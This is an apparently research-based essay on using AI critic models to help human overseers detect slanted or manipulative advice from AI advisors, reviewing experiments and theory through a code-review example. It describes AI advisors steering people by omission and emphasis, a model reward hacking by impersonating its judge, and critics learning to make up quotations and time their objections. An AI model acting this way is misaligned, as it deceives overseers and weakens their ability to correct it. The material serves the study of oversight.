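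The script probably explains the difference. It called for five distinct kinds of conduct, and the classifier's instructions described much the same five. No such description comes with an advisor whose slant is a product of its training, so a critic's accuracy on scripted manipulation is likely to overstate its accuracy in actual use. Even within this study, the classifier had matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it.

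False alarms also build up over a conversation, so an overseer learns little from the fact that the critic has objected at least once. If a critic wrongly objects to a share *f* of fair messages, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Among participants who could dismiss the warnings, the *AI Watchdog* classifier objected to about 4 of the 18 unscripted messages, or 23%. A critic that wrongly objected at that rate would raise at least one false alarm in more than 90% of ten-message conversations with a fair advisor. At a rate of 2%, it would still do so in 18% of them.

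A real critic should therefore avoid diagnosing the advisor's motives. Even researchers who had designed the study agreed only moderately on claims like "The advisor is trying to wear you down." The critic should instead make claims that the overseer can check, such as "The advisor has not compared the option with the lowest fee."

### What form a live warning should take

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared four kinds of help with none, using 30 people for each. They measured how often people accepted what the advisor was steering them towards.

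| Help | Followed the steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Each live warning included the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the message, but no verdict. Only the dismissable version differed significantly from no help. The researchers had predicted that making people write a reply would strengthen the warning, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that writing may distract people from the advice or lead them to justify the choice they were already making, but they measured neither. The groups were small, so the other kinds of help may also have worked.

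One of the choices was close to a pure test of slanted emphasis. The advisor described one hotel warmly over several sentences and its rival in a single plain sentence, although the first hotel had lower ratings and cost more. Half of the people without help chose the first hotel (15 of 30), compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings (4 of 30). This is the best available evidence that a critic can counter slanted emphasis, but it rests on a single choice by 60 people. For many of the other choices, such as whether to accept a suggestion paired with a compliment, following the advisor was not clearly a mistake. The overall fall from 71.7% to 53.7% therefore shows less steering, but not necessarily better decisions.

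Participants' own reports did not reliably show whether the warnings had worked. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones, and those who received warnings did not report noticing more manipulation than those who didn't. An overseer who says she saw no steering may still have been steered, and a critic may have helped her without her knowing.

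In the DISARM study, participants' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points out of 100 whether or not they saw warning labels. The labels reduced people's trust in the advisor's intentions more than their plans to act on its advice, so an overseer may distrust an advisor and still do much of what it recommends.

A warning should therefore include a next step. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages that participants wrote in conversations with DISARM. Participants went along without resistance in 40.5% of the messages, asked for another perspective in only 5.5%, and challenged the advisor's motives in 4.6%. Participants who resisted less moved further towards the advisor's view, though they may have been easier to persuade.

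The warning should also be short. In early interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that participants rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation but did read brief labels attached to the messages.

In the code-review case, suppose that the overseer has spent six turns discussing the 250 hours that review takes each month, and the advisor now asks whether it should draft the announcement that review will end. A useful note would be:

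> You have compared only two options, reviewing every change and reviewing none. According to the log, 16 of the 20 rejections came from 100 security-critical changes, which take 25 hours to review. Ask for a comparison that includes reviewing only those changes before you decide.

The note makes no claim about the advisor's intentions, and the overseer can check it against the log. Had it come after two turns, it might have been a false alarm, because the advisor could still have raised the third option itself. The best time to report an omission is when the advisor sums up the choices or the overseer is about to decide. A request for access or approval needs an immediate warning, because her answer may take effect at once. In the file-access task, for example, participants decided during the conversation instead of at the end.

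The overseer should put the question to the advisor in her own words and keep the critic's note private. If she pastes the note into the conversation, the advisor learns what the critic looks for and can adapt. None of the three experiments tested an advisor trained to get past its critic, so their results may not hold for one that has had the chance to learn how.

Sometimes the overseer should respond to a warning by leaving the conversation. Smith and colleagues describe the danger of a "protective honeypot", an interface that exposes manipulation but implies that continuing is safe. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study could not show when people would have left. If the critic's notes prove correct several times in one conversation, the overseer should end it and take the question, with the records, to another source.

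## Placing the critique in the overseer's decision

An organisation that sets up a critic also has to decide what the critic argues against and when the overseer reads its objections. Both choices matter because she usually starts with a view. In the code-review case, suppose she distrusts the AI agent and plans to keep reviewing every change. A critic that attacks the advice to drop review will make her more confident in her plan, while one that attacks her plan will push her towards the advice. In either case, she could overlook the third option of reviewing only the security-critical files.

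### The advisor's recommendation or the overseer's opinion

A devil's advocate argues against a favoured view to test it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and varied whose view it opposed. Their 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI model, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's decision.

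The researchers deliberately weakened the AI model by removing Black defendants with few previous offences from its training data. In the pool of test cases, the model was correct for only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Groups saw an even mix of four kinds of defendant, so the AI was correct about 56% of the time.

The researchers tested four critics. Each opposed either the AI's prediction or the majority's first view, and either posted three short objections and then stayed out of the discussion or kept replying to members who took the side it opposed. Only the critic that opposed the AI and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a critic (p = 0.047). This evidence is weak because all four critics were compared with the same control group. Even if none had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test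 could be as high as one in five. Critics that opposed the AI also did better than critics that opposed the majority, but that difference could also be chance (p = 0.064).

An overseer most needs a critic to reduce how often people follow the AI when it is wrong, and no critic did this significantly for the groups. The critics that opposed the AI had its prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained it, which Chiang and colleagues suggest might have helped.

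Participants with the most successful critic rated their own performance the lowest of any group. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than participants without a critic did. An organisation that chose a critic by asking people how well the discussion went might therefore have rejected this one.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, studied individuals instead of groups. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, received help from an AI and then chose again. The AI had one of three roles:

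- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without recommending one.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice, and suggested an alternative.

People were right about 80% of the time on their own. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% of the time for the others. When the AI was more accurate, people did best if it made a recommendation. When it was less accurate, they did best with the analyser, although only the analyser's lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The devil's advocate generally helped people avoid the AI's mistakes but also made them miss more of its correct answers. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of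 AI accuracy.

The devil's advocate always objected, even when the AI agreed with the participant. People's first choices were right about 80% of the time, so about the same share of its objections were to correct answers. Similarly, if nine in ten of an advisor's recommendations are sound, a critic that always opposes the advisor will object to sound advice nine times in ten. Chiang and colleagues' critics opposed an AI that was right only slightly more than half the time, so constant opposition did less harm there than it would with a strong advisor.

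The critic should therefore not automatically oppose either side. It should first compare the advice with the evidence, and it should be free to find nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues' analyser supports this approach when the advisor is unreliable, because comparing every option can help the overseer without telling her which to choose. This support is limited because the study was exploratory, had little more than 20 people in each condition, and used an AI that could only highlight words, whereas a language model can explain an objection.

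### The overseer's own reasoning

A critic can also examine the overseer's reasons without opposing her conclusion, which could reveal a gap in reasoning that she shares with the advisor. In the code-review case, she might reject the advisor's recommendation but still accept the two options and the overall rejection rate it depends on.

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this approach on house prices. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. They also chose which of eight facts about the house supported their prediction and said how confident they were. The system then worked as follows:

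1. A statistical model calculated how likely the participant's prediction was, given only the facts that the participant had chosen.
2. It added each omitted fact in turn and recalculated. If the probability rose or fell by more than 4 percentage points, the system asked about that fact.
3. It removed each chosen fact in turn. If the probability rose by more than 4 points without it, the fact was a poor reason for the prediction.
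4. It looked for a set of facts that supported a different price band.
5. For each problem, the participant first estimated how the change would affect their confidence. Only then did the system show its own estimate, together with figures from past sales.

Suppose someone predicts a high price for a house because of its kitchen and living area, and the model estimates a 60% chance of a high price from those two facts. If adding the house's age lowers the estimate to 50%, the system displays a question about how the age affects the person's confidence. It never shows which price band the model predicts.

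The study's 402 participants each used this system, plain AI recommendations, an analyser like Ma and colleagues', or no AI. The AI was right about 8 of the 10 houses for which participants had help.

| | Plain recommendation | Questions about the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Mental demand, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

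Discrimination improved from 12.8 to 17.6 points, but people also agreed with the AI less often when it was right. They were not significantly more accurate than any other group, including people without AI, whereas people given plain recommendations were more accurate than those without AI.

The advisor's accuracy explains much of this. In a choice between two options, following wrong advice 12.7 points less often would outweigh following correct advice 7.9 points less often only if the advisor were right less than about 62% of the time. The house-price task had three possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one did not guarantee choosing the right one, and the advisor would have had to be even less accurate for the questions to help.

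The questions may not fully explain why participants agreed less often with wrong predictions. People who received the questions never saw the AI's prediction, so they couldn't copy it. Each participant also had help with only two houses that the AI got wrong. Of the 102 who gave a usable answer, 75 would have preferred plain recommendations, and some complained of too much information or more self-doubt. The drop in agreement with wrong predictions appeared only among people who knew something about property, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. Many overseers would fit one of these descriptions, but results for subgroups are less certain than the main comparison.

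A critic can help an overseer by asking whether a fact would change her view before revealing it. Suppose she has written that she would drop review because it takes 250 hours and rejects only 2% of changes. The critic could first ask, "Would it change your view if most of the rejections came from one group of files?" If she says it would, the critic can show her that 16 of the 20 rejections came from the security-critical files. That figure is harder for her to dismiss because she said the distribution mattered before she knew which decision it supported.

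Because all the facts and price bands were on the screen, the study could test only whether people reconsidered facts they had left out, not whether such questions reveal a missing option. The questions take extra effort, so they make most sense when a decision is hard to reverse or the advisor's record is poor.

### Before the advice, with it or afterwards

The overseer could write down her own view before reading the advice, read the critique together with the advice, or read the critique afterwards. All the experiments above asked people for a first judgement, so none compared these arrangements. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work in which making an unaided judgement before seeing the advice interrupted people's automatic acceptance of it. The other evidence on timing is less direct.

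In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the language model they could consult was right most of the time, and its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Everyone first gave an answer and a probability. Half then read the model's arguments for both answers. Finally, all participants questioned the model for as long as they liked and revised their answers.

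Reading arguments for both sides reduced people's deference to the model. Recchia and colleagues measured deference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that someone gives to the model's answer. The log-odds rose by an average of 1.07 among people who had read both arguments and 1.60 among those who hadn't. These shifts would take a person from 50% to 74% and 83% respectively.

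People who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved from their first answer to their last. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%, so deferring less was not enough to make people more accurate than the model they were checking.

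The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. These scores seem to add the squared errors for both answers, so always answering "50%" would score 0.5. They are therefore not comparable with the scores from the COVID-19 debates.

Lower confidence can be a fault. Someone who is right on three questions out of four gets a score of 0.375 by saying "75% sure" each time, and a worse score of 0.42 by saying "60% sure". The people who read both arguments were about as accurate as the others but less confident in a model that was usually right. A critique can therefore leave an overseer too doubtful of good advice even when she makes the same decision. Recchia and colleagues warn that their result may not recur where the model is less reliable or people defer to it less.

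The transcripts also show how people overcame a wrong answer from the model in 72 cases. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer when they asked. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceived people consistently. A slanted advisor can be just as consistent, because it can leave something out without contradicting itself.

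Participants saw the arguments for both answers after their first judgement but before their conversation with the model. The experiment therefore gives some support to showing the overseer opposing considerations before she has spent long with the advisor. It does not show that this works better than showing them later, because no participants were given the arguments at a later stage.

### Separate judgements, combined afterwards

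A more radical arrangement keeps the AI's recommendation away from the people deciding. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure with no critic, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides, also without the AI's influence.

Instead of running it with new participants, the researchers reconstructed its results from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of each possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided. They then compared the results with decisions by people who had received the AI's advice. The combined judgements were more accurate by 4.45 percentage points overall, and by 0.2 to 6.6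 points in the individual datasets.

The difference comes from what happens when the first person disagrees with the AI.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who received the AI's advice switched to its answer | 34% | 20% |
| A second person, judging separately, gave the AI's answer | 71% | 53% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person gave the AI's answer much more often in both cases. Discrimination between right and wrong AI answers was only slightly better, at 18 points instead of 14. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from accepting more answers from an AI that was right 77% of the time.

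This makes the procedure a poor defence against a bad advisor. When the AI was right, separate judgements were 10.4 points more accurate than advice-taking, but when it was wrong, they were 11.89 points less accurate. If those differences stayed the same, separate judgements would be more accurate overall only if the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A second person who judges independently can still make the same mistake as the AI, because a case that misleads an AI may well mislead people too.

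The procedure also needs people who can judge the case on their own. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is right with probability *ha* + *h*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only the first person or only the AI is right, and the second person must also be right. With *h* at 70% and *a* at 80%, the result is about 83%, better than either alone. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, for which the formula gives about 69%, far below the AI alone.

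A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That may be practical for thousands of similar decisions, but the policy on code review is a single decision. Like a debate with fixed sides, the procedure also can't add a missing third policy.

An overseer can make an independent first judgement without adopting the whole procedure. Before she opens the advice, she can spend five minutes with the log writing down the options she would consider, the one she favours and her main reasons. If the advice omits one of her options, she can then see that herself. The critic can also examine her list as well as the advice, but she should not show it to either model until both have finished their own work, because they may otherwise adapt to what she already thinks.

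The note also carries a risk, because people in Berger and colleagues' datasets often kept a wrong first answer after receiving correct advice. The data do not show that recording the answer caused this, but an overseer should still treat her note as a starting point she doesn't need to defend. She should also avoid making a second provisional decision between reading the advice and reading the critique, since that would give her another position to defend. A reasonable default is to read the critique directly after the advice.

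### Whether an assigned objection counts for less

The critic looks for faults because someone told it to, and research on human groups suggests this may weaken its effect. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that role-played dissent can stimulate less thought than dissent from someone who sincerely disagrees. Chiang and colleagues, who review this research, explain that people playing the part may argue less persuasively because they don't believe their own position, and that they may also worry about how the group will see them.

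Earlier evidence was more favourable to devil's advocates. Ma and colleagues cite studies, including one from 1986 by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, in which such roles sometimes led to better decisions than plain recommendations did. Schwenk's 1990 work also supports the technique. The two sets of findings are compatible, because assigned dissent can be better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent.

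It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. A model has no social standing to lose, so it avoids one problem that human devil's advocates face. But Chiang and colleagues did not compare assigned with sincere dissent, since they instructed all four of their critics to object. They mention insincerity only as one possible reason why the critics that opposed the majority had so little effect. Another is that these critics lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Ma and colleagues and Tian and colleagues did not compare assigned with sincere dissent either.

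In the transcripts from Chiang and colleagues' experiment, a model that had to keep objecting sometimes repeated an argument until the group decided to ignore it. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". The model also kept asking about facts that nobody had, which led to jokes and some frustration. These failures may be due as much to the model being old as to the role it was given.

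An organisation can get some of the benefit of sincere dissent without settling whether a model believes anything. The critic already lists the options before it sees the advice. It can also choose one then, and later object only where the advice differs from its choice in a way that matters. The overseer can then take an objection as a sign that a separate analysis reached a different conclusion, which she could not do if the critic always had to object. The evidence in a mandatory objection may still be worth checking.

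The organisation should tell the overseer whether the critic was free to agree with the advice or had to argue against it. A critic that was free to agree should state its own preferred option beside its objections. If the critic had to argue against the advice, the overseer should judge each objection purely on its evidence. A simple experiment could test whether knowing this changes how carefully people think, by giving everyone the same objection and telling only half of them that the critic had no choice.

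## Keeping the critic's framing from replacing the advisor's

A critic can slant a decision in the same ways as an advisor. In the code-review case, suppose the critic ignores most of its brief and writes this:

> Reviewers stopped 20 faulty changes last month. At that rate, dropping review, which the advisor called safe, would let about 240 faulty changes a year into the company's software, and nobody has worked out how much damage the worst of them could do.

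Each sentence is accurate if reviewers rejected only faulty changes. The overseer was about to drop review, but the critique alarms her and she keeps reviewing everything. The critic was right that the advice was overconfident, but its own framing is no better. It turns the rejections into a yearly total and leaves out the hours. Like the advisor, it also omits the option of reviewing only the 100 security-critical changes.

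The example combines three problems. The critic's view can replace the advisor's because it comes last or sounds more alarming, even if the evidence for it is no stronger. The overseer can also become too cautious, as some people with honest advisors did in *LLM Wardens*, and reject sound advice without adopting the critic's view. Finally, the advisor and critic can both treat the decision as a choice between the same two policies, so even a balanced argument leaves out the best policy.

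### When opposed interests bring out hidden facts

Economists have worked out when an opponent will expose what the other side hides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who gets her facts from people with a stake in her decision. These people can withhold facts but cannot state false ones, because she can verify whatever they tell her. Slanted advice that contains only true statements fits this description well. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between the interested parties can lead her to the right choice even if she never wonders what they have left out.

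Let *d\** be the choice she would make if she knew everything that the parties know. Suppose she is about to choose something else, *d*, because someone has kept a fact back. If at least one party who knows that fact prefers *d\** to *d*, that party gains by disclosing everything, because she then chooses *d\**. She therefore never settles on *d* while that party can still speak, and *d\** is the only choice that gives nobody a reason to say more.

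In the code-review case, suppose the advisor always prefers less review, the critic always prefers more, and both have the figures. If the overseer leans towards reviewing everything, the advisor does better by telling her about the security-critical files, because 25 hours of review is closer to its preference than 250. If she leans towards dropping review, the critic does better by telling her about them. Either way, she learns of the third option, although it is neither model's first choice.

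The result doesn't hold in a debate with fixed sides, where neither model gains by mentioning a third option. It also fails if the two models have the same preferences, or if neither has identified the third option. Assigning two models to opposite sides therefore doesn't guarantee the conditions the theory requires. The models need opposed preferences over all the options, including those neither favours.

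### When both sides explain the same facts

Milgrom and Roberts also assume that the listener draws the right conclusion once she has all the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, drop that assumption. In their theory, everyone can already see the data, and persuaders compete by offering interpretations of it. The listener adopts the interpretation under which the data was most probable. A persuader can exploit this rule by looking at the data first and then designing an interpretation to fit it.

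Suppose reviewers rejected 8, 6, 4 and 2 changes in four successive weeks, out of 250 each week. The advisor says that the agent is improving, so review is no longer necessary. The critic says that the reviewers are getting tired and missing more faults, so the company should strengthen review. The decline may also be due to chance, with no change in the agent or the reviewers. If rejections averaged a steady five a week, counts at least this uneven would occur roughly a quarter of the time.

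An overseer who judges explanations by how well they fit the data will still dismiss luck. The observed counts are (8/5)<sup>8</sup> × (6/5)<sup>6</sup> × (4/5)<sup>4</sup> × (2/5)<sup>2</sup>, or about 8.4, times as probable if rejections fall in exactly the proportions 8 : 6 : 4 : 2 as they are if the rate is steady and the decline is luck. The advisor's and the critic's explanations both predict this decline, so they share that advantage. The overseer can't use the log to choose between them and will probably side with whichever she found more plausible to begin with.

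Competition makes each persuader look for a story that fits the data better than its rival's, and the truth may fit worse than either. According to the theory, such stories can change the decision-maker's beliefs only so far. An interpretation that makes the data certain whatever the true state of affairs fits perfectly but gives her no reason to change her mind. "Counts like these always bounce around" is close to such an interpretation. Two competing persuaders can therefore also explain away evidence that should have changed her mind, and leave her where she started.

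The remedy is a check whose result would depend on which explanation is right. Fresh reviewers could recheck the fourth week's 25 security-critical changes, which would take a little over six hours at 15 minutes each. They should find about five missed faults if the original reviewers had tired while the agent stayed the same, and few or none if the agent had improved. A critic that offers its own explanation of the records should name a check of this kind, so that the overseer doesn't have to choose between explanations by how persuasive they sound.

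### Experiments with competing political frames

In a typical political science experiment on framing, people are more willing to allow a rally by an extremist group if the question stresses free speech than if it stresses the risk of violence. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, pointed out that most such experiments gave each person only one frame, whereas political campaigns present opposing frames. When they presented both frames together, the effects largely cancelled out, and people's answers followed their values more closely.

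Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that the effect of competing frames depends on how strong they are. They had people rate how persuasive various frames were, then varied the number, strength and direction of the frames that other participants read about urban growth and an extremist rally. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. Strong frames outweighed weak ones, and repeating the weak ones did little to change this. Strength here means persuasiveness to an audience, and an inaccurate or one-sided argument can be persuasive. If the critic's "240 faulty changes a year" is a stronger frame than the advisor's "250 hours a month", it can replace the advisor's framing for that reason alone.

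The timing of competing messages also affects how much weight people give each one. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together again cancelled each other out. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had weighed the messages carefully as they read held on to the view they had formed first.

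The critic therefore doesn't always gain from going last. An overseer who skims the advice on Monday and reads the critique on Thursday may follow the critic because she has half forgotten the advice. If she reached a firm view on Monday, she may follow the advisor instead. Reading the critique right after the advice reduces both risks, and if the decision comes days later, she should reread both together.

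These experiments measured opinions on public policy, where no answer was correct. When frames cancel, people end up near the opinion they would have held without either, which helps an overseer only if her unaided judgement was sound. The participants also answered on a scale the researchers set, so the results do not show whether two frames would lead anyone to an option that the scale left out.

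### What training rewards a critic for

An organisation can instruct a critic to be fair, but the critic's behaviour also depends on its earlier training. Suppose a critic earns one point in training whenever the overseer changes her mind. Silence earns nothing, so the critic does best by objecting even to sound advice whenever it has some chance of persuading her. Now suppose it earns one point for an objection that holds up when someone checks it, and loses *k* points for one that does not. An objection with probability *v* of holding up earns *v* − *k*(1 − *v*) points on average, which is positive only if *v* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The critic should therefore object when it is more than 50% sure the objection will hold up if *k* = 1, and more than 80% sure if *k* = 4.

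The second rule is better but has two weaknesses. A critic could collect points for true but trivial objections, so the person who checks them must also ask whether each one could change the decision. A large penalty could also make the critic keep quiet about a serious omission that it is only 60% sure of.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a critic was rewarded for winning. The researchers trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results. In one arrangement, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model was rewarded with the share of favourable votes. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded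 with the share of votes against the solution.

Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near that peak as training went on.

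This is good evidence that a critic can restrain the model it criticises, but the critic's own behaviour got worse. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned the same habits whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws or to present the strongest case against every solution. These habits included pointing out skipped steps and quibbling over the problem's wording. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic also made up quotations from the solution.

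In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every case, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues consider the limits imperfect because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. A similar limit seems sensible for an overseer's critic, because people also tend to find a message more persuasive when it makes more claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. The critic can put its calculations in an appendix that the overseer opens only if she needs it.

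Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, had a worse result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, training made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and increasingly exploited the judge. In runs where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution first, then condemn it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had nearly mastered the problems before training, which may partly explain the difference. Neither experiment involved human judges or questions without a definite answer.

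The critic in the Google experiment learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. It made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds by mathematical analysis that learning through debate can suffer badly if the feedback from the party checking the claims is even slightly unreliable, and that opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. An organisation that trains a critic on its overseers' hurried verdicts could therefore teach it bad habits.

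Most organisations will use a general model with a written brief, and these results don't show that such a model would ignore the brief. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics with no special training for the role endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections. But a brief that allows the critic to answer "no material objection" may do little if its developer trained it to win arguments. The organisation can ask the developer how it trained the model and count how often the critic agrees with advice known to be sound.

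### Rewarding objections that last

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, changes what the critic is rewarded for. One model predicts what a person will think about a question when the procedure ends. A second model then tries to say something that will move her view as far as possible from that prediction. The two steps repeat until the prediction stops changing. In theory, the final prediction then describes what she would think after hearing every argument that could move her. The name comes from financial markets, where a price should already reflect all available information.

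Suppose the predictor expects the overseer to end up 80% in favour of dropping review. The critic could mention 240 faulty changes a year, which might make her waver for a few minutes. But if the predictor expects her to return to her earlier view once she sees the hours, its prediction won't change and the critic will earn nothing. Pointing out the security-critical files might lower the prediction to 10% and keep it there. The critic therefore has a reason to raise objections that will still persuade her after a reply, rather than startle her at the last moment.

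If a plausible but mistaken story would still convince a person after she has heard all the arguments, the predictor will learn to expect that, and market making will settle on the mistake. The method also depends on accurately predicting how one person will react to arguments she has not yet heard. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops market making for groups of language models and offers it as a potentially robust alternative to debate. An overseer with a single decision to make can use the idea without training anything, by asking the critic to give the best reply to each of its own objections and drop those that the reply defeats.

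### How many checks an objection needs

The simplest safeguard is to require objections that the overseer can check, but checking can introduce its own errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a procedure in which a person questions a model about one fixed claim and checks details of its answers. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks pass.

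Two formulas describe the risks if every check is equally good. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she does correctly. Let *c* be the lowest chance that she does a check correctly, and *a* the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she gets wrong. Its chance of passing all *n* checks is then at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]<sup>*n*</sup>, however cleverly the model answers. A true claim is sure to pass only when every answer is adequate and she does every check correctly, so its chance of passing is at least (*ac*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

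The following figures use invented values of 20% for *q*, 95% for *c* and 98% for *a*.

| Checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false objection | Lowest chance of accepting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 93% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 87% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 75% |

Each extra check makes the overseer less likely to accept a false objection but more likely to reject a true one. If she can accept a 10% risk of the first mistake and a 15% risk of the second, only a total of two checks meets both limits.

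Several small checks can be more reliable than one large one, because people make fewer mistakes on small tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person verifying a matrix multiplication, either by redoing it or by running five quick random tests that take the same total effort. Under their assumptions about how demanding each task is, the person could accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time when redoing the multiplication and up to 3.3% of the time when using the five tests. Their experiments used models in both roles, so the results don't show how reliably people carry out such checks.

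Random checks work best when errors are common. Suppose the critic lists 16 rejected changes and claims that all touched security-critical files. If 8 of the 16 entries are wrong, checking five random entries gives her a 97% chance of finding at least one error, even if she might draw the same entry twice. If only one entry is wrong, she would need 47 random draws to be 95% sure of finding it, so she should read all 16.

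The analysis covers only claims that are definitely true or false, such as "Sixteen of the 20 rejections came from security-critical files," and not claims such as "the advice gives too little weight to security." As with the advice, the overseer could confirm every figure in the alarming critique and still not learn about the hours or the third option.

### Limiting what the critic can push for

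A brief can require the critic to state its objections and also the best evidence for the advice. In the code-review case, the critic would have to report that reviewing the other 900 changes took 225 hours and produced 4 rejections. An overseer who compared that with the 16 rejections among the 100 security-critical changes could almost arrive at the third option from those figures alone. The overseer would also see both frames together, and in the political experiments frames tended to cancel each other out when people saw them at the same time.

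The critic could satisfy the duty with a token concession, so the brief should require the critic to state the advisor's main reason and any stronger one the advisor missed. The critic should also have to say which side the evidence favors overall, because in Recchia and colleagues' study, arguments for both sides made participants defer less to a model that was usually right.

Another safeguard is to bar the critic from recommending anything. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose this separation for scientific peer review. They argue that whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a verdict, and that someone else should check whether each criticism is supported by evidence, rests on a correct reading of the paper and deserves the influence it would have.

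A small pilot by Wang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that withholding the critic's verdict is enough. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique, without a rating, of one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, just on either side of the acceptance threshold. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the four ratings near the borderline.

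The pilot is only suggestive. It covered one paper, and the four researchers were not the original reviewers, who gave their ratings after the paper's authors had replied. Only two of the four consulted the paper itself. Four ratings drawn at random from the original ones would fall within a point of each other about 7% of the time, so the agreement could be due to chance. When the researchers asked the model to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. If the critique influenced the four readers, it was probably through its choice of strengths and weaknesses, because their ratings did not match the model's. A critic that makes no recommendation can steer an overseer in the same way.

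A ban also hides the option the critic chose before seeing the advice. A reasonable compromise is to put that choice last, after the evidence, so she can compare it with her own reading of the facts.

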